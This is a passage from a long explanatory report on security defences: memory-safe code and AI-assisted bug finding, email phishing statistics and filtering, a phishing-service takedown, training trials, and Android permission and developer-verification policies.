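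Vander Stoep estimated that Android's Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, against about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which engineers caught before release, and more may turn up because the code is young. Still, the Rust estimate would have to be thousands of times too low to erase the difference.

The Android team also spent 25% less time reviewing changes written in Rust, and had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. These results are the strongest support so far for the claim by CISA and its partners that building security in from the start would save money later. Google had described patching, hardening and searching for flaws as recurring costs.

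Safer languages do not completely prevent memory-safety bugs. Bae (2026) reported in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* that a Microsoft team had used AI agents to find such bugs in Rust's standard libraries, including some that ordinary "safe" Rust code could trigger.

### AI speeds up the search

AI agents that look for flaws raise *f* in the model, the fraction of existing flaws fixed each year. The program that gains 200 new flaws a year stays at 1,000 because its engineers fix 20% of them annually. If AI helps them fix 40%, they fix 400 in the first year. The total then falls towards 500, and yearly fixes drift back to 200. An early increase in security patches could therefore mean that the program is improving, but it could also come from a sudden increase in sloppy new code.

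Monthly totals are too erratic to separate the two. Google patched 25 Android vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 216 in November (The Hacker News, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*, 2026). That jump isn't enough to show a trend or an effect of AI.

One hope is that defenders will use AI to find and fix the remaining flaws. Microsoft's work on Rust supports this hope, as does *GitHub's AI agent found 24 Android app vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026), which reports flaws including a location leak and a way to take over Wikipedia accounts. Defenders can run such tools on code before they release it, and a fix removes the flaw for everyone who updates.

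On the other reading, AI mainly helps attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders have missed. *Any Android App Can Shut Down the Phone* (Martin, 2026) describes how the security company Xint took three hours to find a flaw that lets any app turn off a Pixel phone, working from the compiled driver without its source code. Keeping source code secret has never been a strong defence, and it now delays attackers even less. Attackers can also study a patch to learn which flaw it fixes, and Google wrote in 2024 that criminals were exploiting known flaws ever faster.

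If attackers and defenders point similar models at the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws. This raises *p* in Rescorla's inequality and makes keeping quiet about a flaw riskier. The case for finding and fixing flaws is then stronger than it was in 2004, provided that patches reach users quickly. But faster attacks on unpatched machines raise *C*public, which weakens that case. So AI will probably help to reduce the stock of flaws in software that updates itself, such as Chrome, and put people with old phones and neglected servers at greater risk.

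The public evidence from 2026 is too thin to show which effect is larger. It also overrepresents defenders' discoveries, because GitHub and Microsoft publish the flaws they find and criminals don't.

### Feature abuse has no half-life

This arithmetic doesn't apply to feature abuse, which doesn't depend on a supply of mistakes that can run out. Criminals can keep using a macro's commands without using them up, and an AI agent searching Word for flaws would have no reason to report those commands, because they work as designed.

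Macros kept their capabilities throughout the 27 years between the first macro malware and the 2022 block, whereas more than 99% of a fixed stock of flaws with a half-life of 2.9 years would have disappeared in that time. The number of people whose computers would run a stranger's macro did finally fall. That number depends on defaults and on how many people use the feature.

A new restriction can turn some feature abuse into flaws, though. Before 2022, Office was supposed to run a macro from a downloaded file once the user had agreed. After Microsoft decided to block these macros, any gap in the block was a flaw it could patch, such as the disk-image loophole it partly closed in November 2022. Gaps like this can have a half-life, although the abuse of macros itself had none.

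## Email attachments: can a channel open to strangers be closed?

Defenders have largely blocked programs that strangers send by email, but they can't block all mail from strangers. Microsoft could block macros in files from the internet because few people need a stranger's macro, and browser makers could drop plugins once web standards could replace them. But an email address is useful because strangers can write to it. A hospital has to hear from new patients, and an accounts department has to open invoices from new suppliers.

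Defenders have therefore tried to limit what a message can do once it arrives. After 26 years of this, ordinary malware is rare among the attachments that Microsoft detects. But criminals still send billions of phishing messages every quarter to trick people into giving up passwords, money or access.

### Narrowing what a stranger can send

The ILOVEYOU worm began spreading from the Philippines on 4 May 2000. Its attachment was a script that looked like a text file because Windows hid the last part of the file name. When someone opened it, the script overwrote pictures and other files and mailed a copy of itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. It reached millions of computers within days. Most people got it from someone they knew, so advice to beware of strangers didn't help. The worm exploited no software flaw, because Microsoft had designed Windows to run scripts and Outlook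 to let other programs read the address book and send mail.

Microsoft released an update in June that stopped Outlook from opening attachments that can run as programs, with no button to override the block. Outlook also began asking users before it let another program read their addresses or send messages. Microsoft built both measures into later versions. It could be this strict because honest people seldom email programs to each other. The update didn't block Word and Excel files because offices exchange them all day, which helps explain why macro documents later became so useful to criminals.

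The update protected only Outlook users who had installed it. The Sobig worm in 2003 and Mydoom in 2004 carried their own software for sending mail, so they did not need Outlook.

Companies and mail providers also began blocking certain file types on their servers, before a message reached anyone's computer. This protects all users, whatever their mail program. But somebody has to keep the list of blocked types up to date, as became clear when attackers used disk images and OneNote files in 2022 and 2023. The server also has to look inside ZIP files and other archives. By 2004 some worm authors were already password-protecting their archives to prevent this.

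Servers then scanned the remaining files for known malware. Scanning works well against mass mailings, in which thousands of people receive the same file, but it can miss a file that nobody has reported, so security companies have to keep studying new samples and updating their scanners.

Mail servers can catch malware that nobody has seen before by opening suspicious attachments in a sandbox, usually a disposable virtual computer, and delivering them only if nothing harmful happens. This takes computing power and delays the mail, and criminals respond by writing malware that does nothing until it detects signs of a real user.

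Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line, and sender authentication deals with such forgeries. Under a standard called SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. DMARC, introduced in 2012, checks these results against the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails.

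These standards make it harder to impersonate a protected domain, but they don't show that its owner is honest. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft saw one sender reach more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. The messages passed authentication because they came from a properly configured domain in Slovakia, and they contained no malicious link or attachment for a filter to find. The sender posed as an executive and relied on replies to obtain customers' details or redirect salary payments.

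Customers also weaken the checks themselves. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages that forged the domains of business services such as DocuSign, the online document-signing service. Many had failed authentication, and Microsoft had identified them as malicious, but they still reached inboxes because a company or user had set an exception that overrode the protection. Companies usually make such exceptions to let legitimate mail through, much as many organisations loosened Office's macro settings.

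The list of things email filters must check for keeps growing. In July 2026, Microsoft began adding a filter to its email security service that looks for text meant to manipulate AI assistants (Microsoft, 2026).

### What Microsoft counted in 2026

Microsoft publishes a quarterly count of the phishing messages it detects. Most payloads, its term for harmful content such as an infected file or a fake login page, arrive as attachments.

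| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages detected | 8.3 billion | 7.6 billion | 7.3 billion |
| In the quarter's last month | 2.6 billion | 2.4 billion | nearly 3 billion |
| Payloads aimed at passwords | 89–95% | 94–96% | still the main aim |
| Messages with QR codes in the last month | 18.7 million | 8.3 million | far below the March peak |

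Microsoft reported that 78% of email threats in the first quarter relied on links. Malicious payloads made up 19% of attacks in January and 13% in February and March. By the end of the quarter, ordinary malware accounted for only 5–6% of those payloads, and Cybersecurity Dive called delivering it this way almost "an afterthought".

In March, 13% of the 2.6 billion phishing messages that Microsoft detected, or roughly 340 million, had a malicious payload. If 5–6% of those carried ordinary malware, that makes 17 to 20 million messages, less than 1% of the total. The trend continued in the second quarter, when malware was 4–6% of payloads and .exe attachments fell to their lowest monthly volume in June.

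Whether the route has settled by volume depends on how broadly it is defined. By Microsoft's count, sending a program as an attachment has settled, because it became a minor route and has stayed one. Attachments in general have not settled. HTML and PDF files made up 60–70% of payloads in the second quarter, and many of them displayed a fake login page on the recipient's computer or led to one on the web. Email as a whole is even further from settled, since there were only about an eighth fewer phishing messages in the third quarter than in the first.

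That decline may not last. September's total was 41% higher than August's, which puts August at about 2.1 billion and September near January's level. But one month is weak evidence of a trend. In April, for example, Microsoft saw nearly 9 million messages impersonating colleagues or business partners to get money or documents, more than double the number in any previous month. The number fell by 62% in May, and Microsoft attributed the spike to a few very large campaigns.

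The counts have a bias that is hard to correct. They leave out phishing messages that Microsoft misses, so a better filter can make the problem look worse by detecting more of them.

Even for malicious programs, blocking is the main barrier, not the difficulty or expense of sending them. Windows still runs programs, and people can still be persuaded to open them. If mail providers stopped blocking .exe files, criminals could start sending them again the same day. Email differs in this way from Flash, which criminals cannot bring back to people's browsers.

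### Off the file, then off email

Many attachments now serve mainly to hide a link. A QR code, for example, is an image, so a filter that reads only text will miss the web address in it. The victim also scans it with a phone, which the company may not manage or protect. Messages of this kind rose from 7.6 million in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March, then fell back by June to about their mid-2025 level.

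Criminals briefly put more QR codes in the body of the email, but by the second quarter nearly all the codes were in attachments again. PDFs carried 79% of them in April and 58% in June, while the share in Word files rose to 40%. Microsoft has seen criminals alternate between the two formats over the past year.

Other methods need no attachment. In ClickFix attacks, criminals persuade victims to run a harmful command themselves, much as they once persuaded people to enable macros, but there is no document for Office to block. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by Hylender, Langlois and colleagues at the telecoms company Verizon, found that ClickFix still made up only 2.7% of about 8,500 attacks that security software blocked in people's browsers. Ordinary phishing pages and malicious downloads were far more common.

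Criminals have also moved to the phone and to Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and calling program. By the end of June 2026, Microsoft was seeing nearly ten times as many malicious Teams calls each week as in mid-2025. The callers most often posed as IT help desk staff. Microsoft's chart shows thousands of attempts a week, far fewer than the billions of emails, but a caller can answer objections and adapt to each victim. In Hylender and colleagues' data, the median simulated attack by phone or text message fooled about 2% of people, against 1.4% for email, but the difference is uncertain because the data included only 35 simulations by phone or text.

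Criminals may have started using Teams because companies did, rather than because they were pushed out of email. Email phishing fell only slightly while the calls multiplied, so most criminals had not left email.

Companies can close Teams to outsiders while colleagues keep using it to talk to each other, a choice they don't have with email. Programs like Teams often let outsiders send contact requests by default, but a company could switch that off and lose little unless its staff regularly use Teams with customers or suppliers. Microsoft reports that people are ignoring or rejecting a growing share of the calls, partly because it has tightened Teams' protections.

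### What happened when a supplier disappeared

Defenders can go after the businesses that criminals rely on, rather than block a type of message. One was Tycoon2FA, which had rented out fake login pages since August 2023. Its pages could defeat some forms of two-step login, in which people enter a code as well as a password. In early March 2026, Microsoft, the European police agency Europol and several other companies disrupted its servers.

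The table shows how many phishing messages Microsoft linked to Tycoon2FA. Microsoft gave only percentage changes for March and April, so those two counts are calculated from February's count.

| Month | Messages |
|---|---|
| Average month, July to December 2025 | 15.1 million |
| February 2026 | 8.9 million |
| March | about 7.6 million |
| April | about 5.9 million |
| May | 1.5 million |
| June | 1.2 million |
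| July | about 21,000 |

Microsoft reported that Tycoon2FA's volume had fallen 92% by June from its monthly average in the second half of 2025. That figure slightly overstates the effect of the March operation, because volume had already more than halved between December and January. Microsoft suggested that the holidays and its own earlier action against RedVDS, a service many Tycoon2FA customers used to send their mail, had contributed to that earlier drop. From February to June, volume fell about 87%. The steepest drop came in May, two months after the operation, while the group was still trying to rebuild with new hosting companies.

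Criminals who lost Tycoon2FA at first seemed to have rented similar services instead. Many phishing pages sit behind a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from machines, which stops automatic scanners from seeing the fake login page. Tycoon2FA hosted 76% of these pages in December 2025. Its share dropped to 41% in March, but the total number of phishing attacks using CAPTCHAs more than doubled to 11.9 million. Microsoft concluded that the technique was spreading to other phishing kits.

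By June, however, there were only 2.2 million of these attacks, and Tycoon2FA had 12% of the pages. If its share of the messages was similar, everyone else's attacks fell from about 7 million in March to 1.9 million in June. Microsoft found that no other service had replaced Tycoon2FA at a comparable scale. The macro block seems to have caused much more displacement.

This may be because the macro gangs ran their own operations and could invent or copy new methods, whereas Tycoon2FA's customers rented skills they may have lacked. Something similar happened when the exploit kit Angler disappeared in 2016. A takedown probably does the most damage when many criminals depend on one supplier.

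The takedown had little effect on phishing as a whole. Even in the second half of 2025, Tycoon2FA's 15 million messages a month were well under 1% of the phishing Microsoft was detecting each month by early 2026. Phishing behind CAPTCHAs also picked up again in the third quarter. Tycoon2FA's messages may have done more harm than most, because they could defeat two-step logins. Microsoft led the takedown and did the counting, so it had an interest in a good result.

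Takedowns also have to be repeated. In October, Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) announced another, against a Chinese-language network of phishing-kit operators and a marketplace that sold them tools.

### How intruders actually get in

Message counts can't show how often phishing works, so it helps to look at breaches. Hylender and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Their figures for how attackers got in exclude breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse.

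| How the intruder first got in | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in software | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% |
| Using stolen passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting | 6% |

In pretexting, the attacker wins the victim's trust by talking or writing with them, as the callers on Teams do. Verizon had not tracked it as a way in before, and now counts as pretexting some breaches that it would once have put under stolen credentials. By the old method, stolen credentials would have been 16%, still down from 22% a year earlier. Exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31%.

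Phishing's share was unchanged from the year before, which fits Microsoft's account of a route that is neither disappearing nor becoming dominant. But the 16% includes links, attachments and text messages, so it doesn't measure how many intruders got in through a file. Stolen passwords also matter more than the table suggests. Intruders used them at some stage in 39% of breaches, and some of those passwords probably came from earlier phishing.

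The rise in exploited flaws may be due to attackers moving away from email, but slow patching explains it at least as well. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. The typical company also had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11.

Hylender and colleagues acknowledge limits in their data. Nearly a hundred organisations contribute cases, and the mix changes from year to year. A breach enters the data only if somebody notices it and a contributor learns of it. Verizon also collected more data on large, public extortion campaigns than before. If one gang uses the same flaw against hundreds of companies, the share of breaches involving flaws rises and every other share falls, even if phishing is as common as ever. And because Verizon analysed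 more breaches than in any previous year, phishing's share could stay steady while the number of phishing cases rose.

The same authors give a higher estimate of malware's share of email attacks than the share below 1% implied by Microsoft's figures. Among attacks that companies' mail gateways blocked, 10% carried malware and 80% were plain phishing. The two sources cover different customers and periods, and may classify links to malware differently. In both, malware is much less common than phishing, but only Microsoft's data suggest that it has almost disappeared.

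### Can training close the gap?

Companies train staff to recognise phishing because filters let some of it through. Many also send fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Companies spend heavily on this training, and insurers often require it.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre ran eight rounds of fake phishing emails between January and October 2023 and assigned each employee to one of five groups. Those in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other groups who clicked saw a lesson, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email that had fooled them.

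Training helped only a little. Trained employees had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than the control group, and their average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password got 1.8% of people to click, while one about a change to vacation policy got 30.8%. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

A small reduction in clicks helps even less against an attacker who needs only one. Suppose 14% of untrained employees click on a certain email, training cuts this to 12.3%, and each person decides independently. If an attacker emails 20 people, the chance that at least one clicks falls from about 95% to 93%.

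Part of the problem was that people ignored the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Among employees in the interactive groups, those who had finished a lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. They may have learned something, or more careful people may be likelier to finish a lesson. Each extra reading page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking, perhaps because only people who click repeatedly see several lessons.

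The medical centre also required annual security training, but employees who had recently completed it did no better on the fake emails than those who had done it long before.

KnowBe4, which sells security training and had supplied the annual course, disputed these conclusions. In SC Media's *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, its spokesman Roger Grimes, who acknowledged his bias, called such studies limited and said they never ran training the way KnowBe4 recommends, with fake phishing at least once a month. He said click rates among its customers fall from more than 30% to under 5%. KnowBe4 (2026) reported in July that click rates fell 79%, to 4.2%, after a year of training, based on an analysis of 14.8 million users.

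Grimes's objection about frequency isn't very strong, since UC San Diego Health sent a fake email roughly once a month. A better objection is that the lessons reached only people who clicked, and most of them closed the page. A company that got its staff to do the exercises might benefit more.

KnowBe4's figures cover far more people, but a fall in clicks over a year doesn't show that training caused it. Staff may leave, or the fake emails may become easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, 9.6% of people clicked on a fake DocuSign message and 1.85% on one about a login problem. A company that switched from the first email to the second would see clicks fall by 81% even if its training had no effect. Only a control group that receives the same emails can rule out these explanations.

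The same doubt applies to *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which reported a 52% fall in susceptibility over six to eight months of fake phishing with immediate feedback. The researchers assigned groups at random but acknowledged that this did not fully rule out other explanations. They also found that new employees were less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing. If so, a company that hires steadily will always have inexperienced people to train.

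*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier experiment, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Lessons shown after a click did not make employees more resistant to phishing, and could even make them more susceptible. But employees were good at reporting suspicious emails throughout, and their reports revealed new campaigns quickly without creating too much work for the company.

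Companies make better use of employees by asking them to report suspicious emails than by expecting everyone to be careful. An attacker who emails 1,000 employees may need only one to click, but a few early reports may be enough for the security team to remove the copies that nobody has opened yet.

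## App permissions: can asking the user carry the load?

Asking people what an app may do has not been enough to protect their phones, and Google and Apple have spent more than a decade reducing the number of decisions users have to make. When Android listed an app's permissions before installation, few people read the list and fewer understood it. People make better choices when asked while using the app, but a scammer can still talk them into agreeing. The most durable part of the design is the sandbox every app starts out in, which requires no decision from the user.

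### What an app can do before it asks

On a traditional desktop computer, a program can do anything the person who starts it can do. Ransomware can therefore encrypt someone's photos without breaking the system's rules, because the owner is allowed to change those files. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes how Android avoids this. Android gives each app a private folder and its own user account, the kind that older systems gave to people. The user, the developer whose app holds the data and Android itself must all agree to anything beyond that. A game can't read a banking app's private files even if someone has tricked the phone's owner into allowing it, because the bank's developer has not agreed.

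Android grants low-risk permissions automatically and asks the user about sensitive ones, such as access to the camera or contact list. For a few of the riskiest, such as installing other apps, an app can't show a prompt, and the user has to grant the permission in the phone's settings. iPhones also sandbox apps and ask about sensitive data. The biggest difference is that Android lets people install apps from any source, while Apple for years limited ordinary iPhone owners to its own store.

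### Few people read the list

Until 2015, Android users installing an app saw a list of the permissions it requested and had to accept them all or cancel.

*Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, tested in 2011 whether this worked. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and interviewed another 25 in a coffee shop while they installed apps on their own phones. Of the survey respondents, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. Among 24 people in the coffee shop, four looked at the list (17%), ten did not look but knew it was there, and ten had never noticed it, including two who thought the page was a legal agreement. Twenty-four people is a small sample, but the survey found a similar rate, and people usually exaggerate their caution in surveys.

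The survey also asked each person what three permissions, chosen at random from eleven, let an app do. Only 8 of 302 people (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of the answers included at least one correct option. Some of the confusion was Google's fault. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls. The system also confused the researchers, who wrote the camera question believing that the camera permission did not cover the photo library, then discovered that any app could view and edit the library with no permission at all.

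Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but ignored it said they used to read it. About 90% of apps showed at least one warning, so a careful reader soon learned that warnings were normal. One woman had worried about apps knowing her location, but gradually stopped because so many of them asked for it. This warning fatigue is fairly sensible when the answer to a permission request is nearly always yes.

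The list did help some people. A fifth of the coffee-shop group could describe in detail a time they cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 read. That might work for a popular app in a store, but it doesn't help someone who receives a link to an app that nobody has reviewed.

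### What apps did afterwards

Even a careful reader of the permission list could not tell how often an app would use its permissions, or when. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) modified Android to record this and lent phones running it to 36 people, who used them as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases the person had no visible sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off. Most requests were harmless. For example, apps running out of sight checked for a network connection about 31,000 times a day on each phone.

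At the end of the week, the researchers showed people screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, and asked whether they would have blocked it. People wanted to block 149 of 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one. Usually they couldn't see why the app needed the data. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said.

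Asking every time would have been impractical. Even if the phones had asked only when an app was about to receive location data, text messages or browsing history, or to send a text, each phone would have asked about 5,100 times a day, or once every 17 seconds. Asking only the first time is too seldom, because someone who shares her location with a map app to find a restaurant has not considered whether the app should also track her trip home. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested that phones should learn which requests would surprise their owners and ask about those.

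### Fewer and better-timed questions

Since Android 6 in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions while people are using them, as iPhone apps already did. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that Google made the change because it had realised people were not equipped to decide at installation. The change also let people refuse one permission and keep the app.

The best evidence that asking helped comes from *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions ran the researchers' app on their own phones for 30 days. The app recorded about 36,000 permission decisions and followed nearly a third of them with a short survey. People were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected, even after adjustment for other differences. So people paid some attention to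 the question, at least when it surprised them.

People also refused fewer requests when the app explained them, 7.1% compared with 15.4% without an explanation. Perhaps honest developers are more likely to give explanations, but the difference isn't entirely reassuring. Cao and colleagues also cite a study of about 83,000 apps that found many explanations were wrong, and a scammer can write a good one too. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted refusals. Some apps explain a request in their own window first, and if the user says no there, Android never shows its permission prompt and records no refusal. The researchers tracked these windows to measure the effect.

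Both refusal rates are far below the 35% of requests that Wijesekera's participants wanted to block. The lower rates come from real decisions, made when the apps chose to ask. The 35% came from people looking back at requests, and 180 of the 423 screenshots showed moments when the app was in the background. If a user grants permission at a sensible moment, the app can also use it at less sensible ones.

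Android 10 (2019) dealt with part of this by adding a third option for location, "Allow only while using the app". In the 2015 data, apps obtained a person's location 4,639 times on an average day, and in 3,881 of these cases (84%) the person had no visible sign of the app. If everyone had chosen the new option, nearly all of those would have stopped. That is an upper limit, since people want some apps to work in the background, such as one that shares their location with family.

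Android 11 extended the option to the camera and microphone in 2020 and added one-time permissions, which lapse soon after the person stops using the app. It also began withdrawing permissions from apps that people hadn't opened for months, since a developer can still update a forgotten app or sell it. Android 12 (2021) let people share only their approximate location, which is enough for a weather app. iPhones had offered this since 2020.

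There is much less evidence about these later changes than about the prompts. Automatic withdrawal has the strongest case in principle, because it works for people who never read a prompt. Mistakes also do little harm, since an app that has lost a permission can request it again.

### Getting data without asking

Some apps get sensitive data without asking the user for permission. For *50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (2019), Reardon and colleagues ran hundreds of thousands of app versions in a test environment and looked for apps that sent out sensitive data they had no permission to read. Hundreds of popular apps and ready-made components that developers add to their apps were doing this.

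Some of them used a side channel, finding the same information somewhere unguarded. For example, a photo often records where someone took it, so an app that can read photos may not need the location permission. Others used a covert channel, in which an app with permission leaves data where an app without permission can collect it.

Better prompts would not have helped, because the apps weren't asking users for permission. Google had to close the gaps. In shared storage, Android 10 began to restrict apps to their own folders and the media files they had created. It also began to remove the location from photos unless an app had permission to see it. These changes were also a late response to the problem Felt and colleagues had stumbled on in 2011.

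An app can also use permissions granted to another app. Android encourages apps to offer services to each other, and an app with permission to send text messages becomes a confused deputy if it will send one for any other app that requests it. Mayrhofer and colleagues list this kind of abuse as a threat. In theory, Android's rule about developers protects against it, since an app offers only the services its developer chose to share, but developers make mistakes.

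These gaps are all flaws, so patches can fix them, but misuse of a permission that the owner knowingly granted is feature abuse.

### Talking the owner into it

Android's most dangerous permission is the one for accessibility services, which can read the screen and press buttons in other apps for people who have trouble seeing or using a touchscreen. A malicious app with this permission can get around much of Android's sandbox. Malware that steals from bank accounts often pretends to be something useful, such as a security update, and urges the phone's owner to turn the service on, much as criminals once urged people to press Office's "enable content" button.

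By 2020 Google had restricted accessibility services because apps were abusing them, even though users had to agree to their use. Android 13 (2022) blocked apps downloaded outside a store from using these services until the user lifted the restriction in the settings. Within about a year, criminals could make such apps look as if they came from a store.

One study of permission prompts shows how readily people grant this power. Cao and colleagues' app needed accessibility services to record people's decisions, so all 1,719 participants had to turn them on for an app from strangers, in exchange for $10. Their choice was reasonable because the researchers were honest and had an ethics board's approval and a clear consent form, but a criminal can copy the form.

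Google now prevents people from making some of these decisions. It has expanded a system, first tested in Singapore, that blocks the installation of apps downloaded through browsers and messaging programs if they request permissions that fraudsters often misuse. In 2025 the system blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 different apps. Google also stopped people from turning off Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, during phone calls, because callers were persuading them to do it.

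### The stores take over part of the job

When Felt and colleagues wrote their paper, Google did not review Android apps and relied on permissions to warn people. It now runs more than 10,000 checks on every app in its Play store. Google (2026) reported the latest totals of blocked apps and banned developers, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* compared them with earlier years.

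| Google Play | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |

Google sees the decline as a sign that its defences discourage criminals. That may be true, but Google also began checking apps before developers submit them, which lets honest developers fix mistakes that would once have got their apps blocked. A fall could also mean that reviewers are missing more. The totals cover all policy violations, not just malware. A more relevant figure for permissions is that in 2025 Google kept 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data, without users having to read a prompt.

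Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that reviewers examined 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, citing privacy violations in more than 443,000. These figures count submissions, so a developer whose revised submission is also rejected may be counted twice.

Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and then changed to commit fraud. Review at submission has the same weakness as asking at first use, because approval on one day is weak evidence of what an app will do later. Apple and Google therefore have to keep checking. Google scans 350 billion apps a day on people's phones, counting each phone's copy of an app separately.

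### Making developers give their names

App stores can review only the apps developers submit. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, reported that Google had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources (those outside an official store) than on Google Play. Google is now extending a Play store rule to apps from all other sources. Google-certified Android phones will not install an app in the normal way unless its developer has proved their identity to Google and registered the app.

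Forsythe, who runs Android app safety at Google, did not explain whether the "90 times" figure is a raw count or allows for how many apps people install from each source. The figure also does not show that Play's identity checks cause the difference, because Play reviews the apps too. Google banned 80,000 developer accounts on Play in 2025 even though it checked developers' identities there.

Like the signatures on ActiveX controls, the rule identifies an app's maker but doesn't show that the app is safe. Google argues that criminals rely on anonymity to come back after each ban. Needing a new identity each time should make that harder, though they could buy or steal one.

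People who value Android's openness were hostile to the rule. Keep Android Open, a campaign against it, overstates its reach by warning that Google will block every app whose developer has not registered, "with no opt-out". Google had softened the rule after complaints, and students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing government ID. The Android Developers Blog (2026) put that limit at 20 in June, but Google has since raised it. Anyone can still install an unregistered app by connecting the phone to a computer and using a developers' tool, or through what Google calls the advanced flow.

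The campaign has a stronger argument about who decides. Mayrhofer and colleagues listed open access among the five rules that define Android's security, and wrote that "central vetting of developers" was not required. Google can reply that it checks developers' identities, not their code. But a volunteer whose free app has 500 users must now register with Google or lose most of them, and someone who writes an app for dissidents may have good reasons to stay anonymous. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate*, most of the work falls on developers outside Play, since many Play developers have already proved their identity.

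Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the rule as adding gates, not ending the freedom to install anything. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven app stores, including Google's, Samsung's and Xiaomi's, and will reach every other source over several months. Developers had already registered apps that account for over 99% of Android installations. Pogorelec notes that the remaining share is small but still matters to the developers whose apps are in it.

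The advanced flow includes a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). This may be the cleverest part of the design, because many scams depend on a caller who frightens the victim and stays on the line until the app is installed, and it is hard to keep someone frightened for a whole day. The 2022 macro block also relied on a slow, awkward override.

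Four countries have had the rule for at least three months longer than the rest, so comparing them with other countries could help measure its effect. But Google picked places where scams through fake apps were common, and it applied the rule first to app stores, while a large share of the malware is found elsewhere. A fall in app fraud there might also mean that scammers had switched to fake websites or phone calls that need no app.

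### Permission to enter an online account

Online accounts use the same design. When a person wants an app to read their calendar or customer records, Google, Microsoft or another provider shows them a page listing the permissions the app requests. If they agree, the provider gives the app an access token, a string of characters that lets it access the account without a password. Companies also connect AI agents to mailboxes this way.

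In May 2017 a worm spread through this system in about an hour. People received an email, often from someone they knew, with a link to open a Google document. The link led to Google's real consent page, where an app that its author had named "Google Docs" asked to manage their email and contacts. The app then sent the same invitation to the contacts of everyone who agreed. It stole no passwords and put no malware on anyone's computer, so two-step login and virus scanners didn't help. Google disabled the app and said the worm had affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could still have been up to a million people because Gmail had more than a billion users.

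The 2017 Google Docs worm spread much as ILOVEYOU had, but with a consent page in place of the attachment. People had little chance of noticing the attack because they expected Google Docs and the request appeared to come from it. Google then tightened its checks on developers and began warning people about apps it had not reviewed. It took nearly a decade longer to apply a similar rule to phone apps from outside the Play store.

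Many companies had given Drift, a website chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, access to their Salesforce accounts, which hold their customer records. In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift to copy these records, without needing to trick any users. Google's researchers put the number of affected organisations at more than 700. The attackers searched the records for passwords and keys that would open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, after the copying had gone on for about ten days.

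The customers had made a reasonable decision about a real product, which later became dangerous through no action of theirs. A token works much like the capabilities that Hardy recommended as a defense against confused deputies, but a thief who has one needs nothing else to use it.

Stealing from many victims is also easier in the cloud. To misuse a phone app's permissions, an attacker generally has to get hostile code onto each phone, perhaps through an update, and the phone maker's scanner may detect it. One company held Drift's tokens, which worked from the attackers' own computers. Cloud providers can copy phone makers by making unused tokens expire and granting access to less data. They can also accept a token only from the app's usual servers, a check phones don't need. Some companies let only administrators approve new apps.

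### A sound base, or consent that never worked?

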